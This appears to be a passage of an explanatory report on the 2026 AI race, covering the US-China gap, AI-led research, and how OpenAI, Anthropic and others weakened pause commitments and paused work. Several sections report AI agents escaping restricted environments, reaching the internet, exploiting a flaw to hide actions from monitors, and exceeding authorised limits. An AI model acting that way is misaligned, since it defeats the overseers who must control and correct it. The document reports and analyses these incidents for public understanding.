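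The effect of export controls is harder to isolate. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before Epoch's comparison of the two countries begins, so the data covers no period without controls. The shortage of chips is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers, who would buy more if they could. But without the controls, a seven-month lag might have been five months, or two. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks recent Chinese gains cast doubt on whether the controls are useful, while 80,000 Hours argues that China could not have kept up without American technology. Both could be right if the controls slow China down but have too many gaps to hold it back for long.

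*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts the rental of chips and its companies guard against distillation. This forecast depends on those measures working. Ahmed also presents Epoch's figure of six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, but Epoch measured only hacking ability.

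### Whether AI-led research will lengthen leads

Most of these causes help followers nearly as much as leaders. AI that does AI research could help leaders more, because a company can keep its best research system to itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

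Those two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. If its share reached 90%, research could in principle go ten times as fast, so a small effect now doesn't rule out a large one later. But the remaining tenth may be the hardest. Hong reports that Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

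Faster AI progress can also speed up further progress. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to yield another 5%, which yields another 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would level off at 20%. If each improvement instead yielded a larger one, progress would keep accelerating, as it does in Sytsma's model when a technology gap reinforces itself. A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken this feedback, however clever the AI researchers became.

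Even without such a runaway loop, unequal access to research AI could widen a lead. Suppose a leader is ahead by seven months of work at today's pace. Its private AI makes its research 1.35 times as fast, while the follower's weaker AI makes the follower's research only 1.1 times as fast. After a year, the lead has grown to ten months of work at today's pace. The follower would then need about nine months to reach the leader's current position, up from a little over six at the start.

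The clearest sign that leads were starting to widen would be rivals falling further behind the leader over several generations of models, on private tests that included each company's best unreleased system. A growing gap between the United States and China would not be enough to show that AI-led research was the cause, since tighter export controls could also produce one. If AI-led research were the cause, the leading company should also be pulling away from American rivals with similar numbers of chips. In the public rankings of November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still close together.

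## What competition has done to AI developers' safety commitments

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies ranked highest in November 2026, all owe their AI work partly to people who thought AI was dangerous and wanted to build it themselves. Their record is the best available test of whether well-intentioned developers can take the lead in a race and remain careful.

### The founders' reasons

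Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, aiming to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board.

Google's strength in AI then became a reason to start a competitor. In a May 2015 email, made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, they and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity as a whole. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

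Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was meant to lower the risk from everyone's AI models by building its own carefully. He thought rivals would adopt its published safety methods and copy its good practices to compete for staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

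Adding a careful competitor makes the race safer only if it doesn't hurry the others too much. Suppose two labs have equal chances of winning, and each would run a 40% risk of disaster if it won. A third joins with the same chance of winning but a risk of only 10%. If its arrival raises the others' risk to 50% each, the overall risk falls from 40% to about 37%, but if it raises theirs to 60%, the overall risk rises to about 43%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A careful lab's founders could argue that rivals would have appeared without them.

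In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a race to the top on safety standards, which encourages others to do both. He believes even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, and if so, this is a bad trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

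### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI tried to address this problem in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI, saying that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

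A believable promise of this kind could make a race much safer. A follower willing to help a rival finish would have very little enmity. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can be completely safe if its follower's enmity is 0.2 or less.

But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival deserved its help. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it was written on the assumption that one project would be visibly ahead. When the lead changes every few weeks, several developers can each believe they are closest to AGI and find a reason to doubt the others' values.

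OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the promise as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to keep OpenAI from taking dangerous risks for unlimited profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement with the restructuring. Euronews reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's new statement of principles had dropped the promise to step aside, although the 2018 charter was still on the company's website in June.

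Altman gave a different reason to be wary of a race with one winner. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. A promise to help whoever finishes first matters less if nobody is going to finish alone. But OpenAI also makes money by sharing AI widely, so this change would have suited the company whether or not Altman was sincere. Removing "safely" from a mission statement is weaker evidence, because a company can do that and still test its models exactly as before.

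### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each of which paired a level of dangerous capability with the safeguards it would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central passage, in which Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outruns the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. For example, Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model was about to become able to help someone make a biological weapon and the company couldn't yet protect the model from theft.

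Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind, and that would be bad for safety. The new policy therefore recommends some safeguards to the whole industry instead of promising that Anthropic will adopt them alone. One is RAND's Security Level 4, a demanding standard of protection against theft. GovAI adds that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard it already had.

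Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy therefore allows Anthropic to continue in a close race, when pausing under the old one would have set it back most.

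Critics of the revision felt misled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the company always had the right to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The author accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. They said this when defending Anthropic against the charge that it had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward.

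The company's argument has some merit. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down drastically while two others race gives up nearly all of its chance of winning, and most of the danger remains. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that other companies might refuse to stop. A promise to pause if rivals also pause would have been more honest, and might have been more useful, since rivals could have responded to it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders instead concluded that if Anthropic can't keep such a commitment, nobody else should be expected to make one.

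Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. The company's 2023 policy was stricter, requiring it to stop unless it had adequate safeguards. A company that wasn't sure whether it could build AI safely would have to pause under the 2023 policy but could continue under Amodei's test.

OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to the outside reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The four companies had also moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their AI. Competition may not be the main cause of that second change, because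 governments are large customers and some executives changed their minds about whether democracies need military AI.

### The pauses of 2026

Promises are only part of the record. In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work that they could have continued:

| Company | Date | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
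| Anthropic | August | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Further training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

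The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

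OpenAI found real faults in just eleven days, though it didn't find all of them on its own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

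These pauses show that AI companies sometimes delay despite competition. They are weaker evidence of good intentions, because a selfish company would also have reasons to pause. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another escape could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms that care only about profit hold back once the danger to their own business is high enough.

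### Amodei's call to slow everyone down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. He thought that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels.

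He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised OpenAI would bring in similar evaluators, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and Musk mentioned no specific policy.

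Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticised Amodei because the only thing Anthropic would do alone was let others inspect it. Slowing down would depend on its competitors and on an antitrust exemption allowing them to discuss it. This fairly describes the September plan, but inspection may have to come first, because no company can safely slow down in return for a rival's promise without a way to check that the rival is keeping it.

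Amodei isn't the only person in the industry who wants a joint slowdown. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The signers may not be typical of their colleagues, but the letter suggests that many people inside the companies see the race as a trust dilemma, in which they would prefer to hold back if others did too.

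Anthropic showed little sign of slowing down in the two months after the September essay. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's own September study had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, so the two claims may be based on different measures.

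### Slowing down alone

On 30 November, in *Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It would start in January instead of November, or later if the company wasn't yet satisfied with its security. No incident had forced the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and was moving over 100 more people. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

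Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better. It now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would slow development most when AI progress was fastest. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by less than a quarter if each generation of AI took 60 days to build the next, but would triple it if each took seven days. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most about four generations a year.

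Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had recently suggested measuring the pace of progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing evenly among eight, and lower is better. This measure would be hard to dispute if every company used the same text. However, perplexity after pretraining wouldn't show the effects of later training on specialised tasks, which now takes a large share of the leading companies' computing power.

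Google made no comparable announcement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. The article also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Le Pogam also fears that rules written around the largest companies would protect them from new competitors.

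### Whether the pauses cost anything

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and was still among the top two companies on Epoch's index, so its pauses had not pushed it out of the leading group. This is very weak evidence about how far caution sets developers back in general. At 14 points a year, an 11-day delay amounts to about 0.4 points on the index and a six-week delay to about 1.6, and Epoch's estimates are not precise enough to detect either. Anthropic had also held back some of its training in August, so OpenAI was not the only company to lose time.

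Any effect of Anthropic's longer delay, six weeks, could not yet be seen in December, because the postponed model would not have been ready by then anyway. A model typically stays in first place for only slightly longer than six weeks, so Anthropic could lose the top position for a while, which is why Amodei called the delay "very substantial". But it is short compared with the lead he thinks American companies have over Chinese ones, which is six to 12 months. If Gan's model is right about how much speed matters, a six-week delay by one of three equal labs would lower its chance of winning the whole race only from 33% to about 31%.

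Developers can therefore tolerate short delays, even near the front of the race. A harder test of their commitments would be a safety problem that took a year to solve while rivals kept going. None of these companies had faced one by December 2026, and their policy changes suggest they didn't want to promise in advance how they would respond.

People still disagree about Anthropic's character partly because they count different decisions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the company's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its weaker scaling policy. Amodei answers with a list of choices that required sacrifice, including a delayed model, a dispute with the American Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the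 sacrifices were real but thinks other considerations forced some of the choices. Calvin's list also includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race to the top that doesn't depend on winning.

### Safety grades and capability rankings

The most direct comparison of developers' carefulness comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three, and the grades are:

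| Company | Place | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.01 | C |
| xAI | 7 | | F |
| Mistral | 9 | | F |

DeepSeek also failed. The top three were also the three strongest companies in the capability rankings that November. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that the same three of nine companies would lead both would be one in 84. The match is evidence against the idea that careless developers always get ahead, but it doesn't show that care helped anyone win.

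Money could explain both results, since a company with large revenues can buy more chips and also hire more safety staff. Capability could also lead to better grades, because governments and customers demand more tests from the companies with the strongest models. The index also rewards disclosure. Reviewers for the previous edition used public material and a survey that only five of the eight companies returned, according to Fortune (2025), so a company that did careful work but published little would get a poor grade. To find out whether safety work helps or hinders a developer, researchers would have to follow similar companies over time after one changed its safety spending for reasons unrelated to its success.

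The four highest-graded companies, with Meta in fourth place, are the same four that weakened their commitments to pause. This is partly to be expected, since a company that never promised much has little to weaken. Still, the best grades went to companies whose standards were getting weaker on at least one important point.

A C+ is also a low mark for the winner. In the December 2025 edition, every company got a D or an F for its plans to control superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it may prefer harsh grading, though that wouldn't obviously favour one company over another. The grades are weak evidence of benevolence, because they don't measure what a company would do with a decisive strategic advantage.

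### What governments have agreed

The American government wants its companies to win the AI race and to be careful. President Trump, who has said that whoever wins AI wins, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The one-page agreement calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

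The Accord could make it harder for companies to cut corners in secret, since an auditor might notice before rivals could. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so companies could choose lenient auditors, or test different things and all claim to have passed. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to do little to slow the race.

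At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government's Super Intelligence Force will report on AI's risks, but it was also set up to make sure that America "continues to lead the World", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

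The United States and China agreed to talk about AI during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept calling the subject artificial intelligence.

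The US and Chinese governments both say they will discuss AI's risks and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but they describe the talks differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of the two countries warning each other about AI agents that nobody can control, and of keeping cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. In Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman presents the talks as a step towards fairer global rules, with a central role for the United Nations. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in November that work on the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

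An incident channel could prevent the kind of false alarm that worried Schelling. If an American company's AI escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick, believable explanation could stop them from retaliating. But governments can report only the incidents they know about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

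Neither government has described the dialogue as a way to limit the speed of AI development. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Amodei's plan has the same difficulty, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's chip supply. China would be agreeing to a slower race in which its rival meant to stay ahead.
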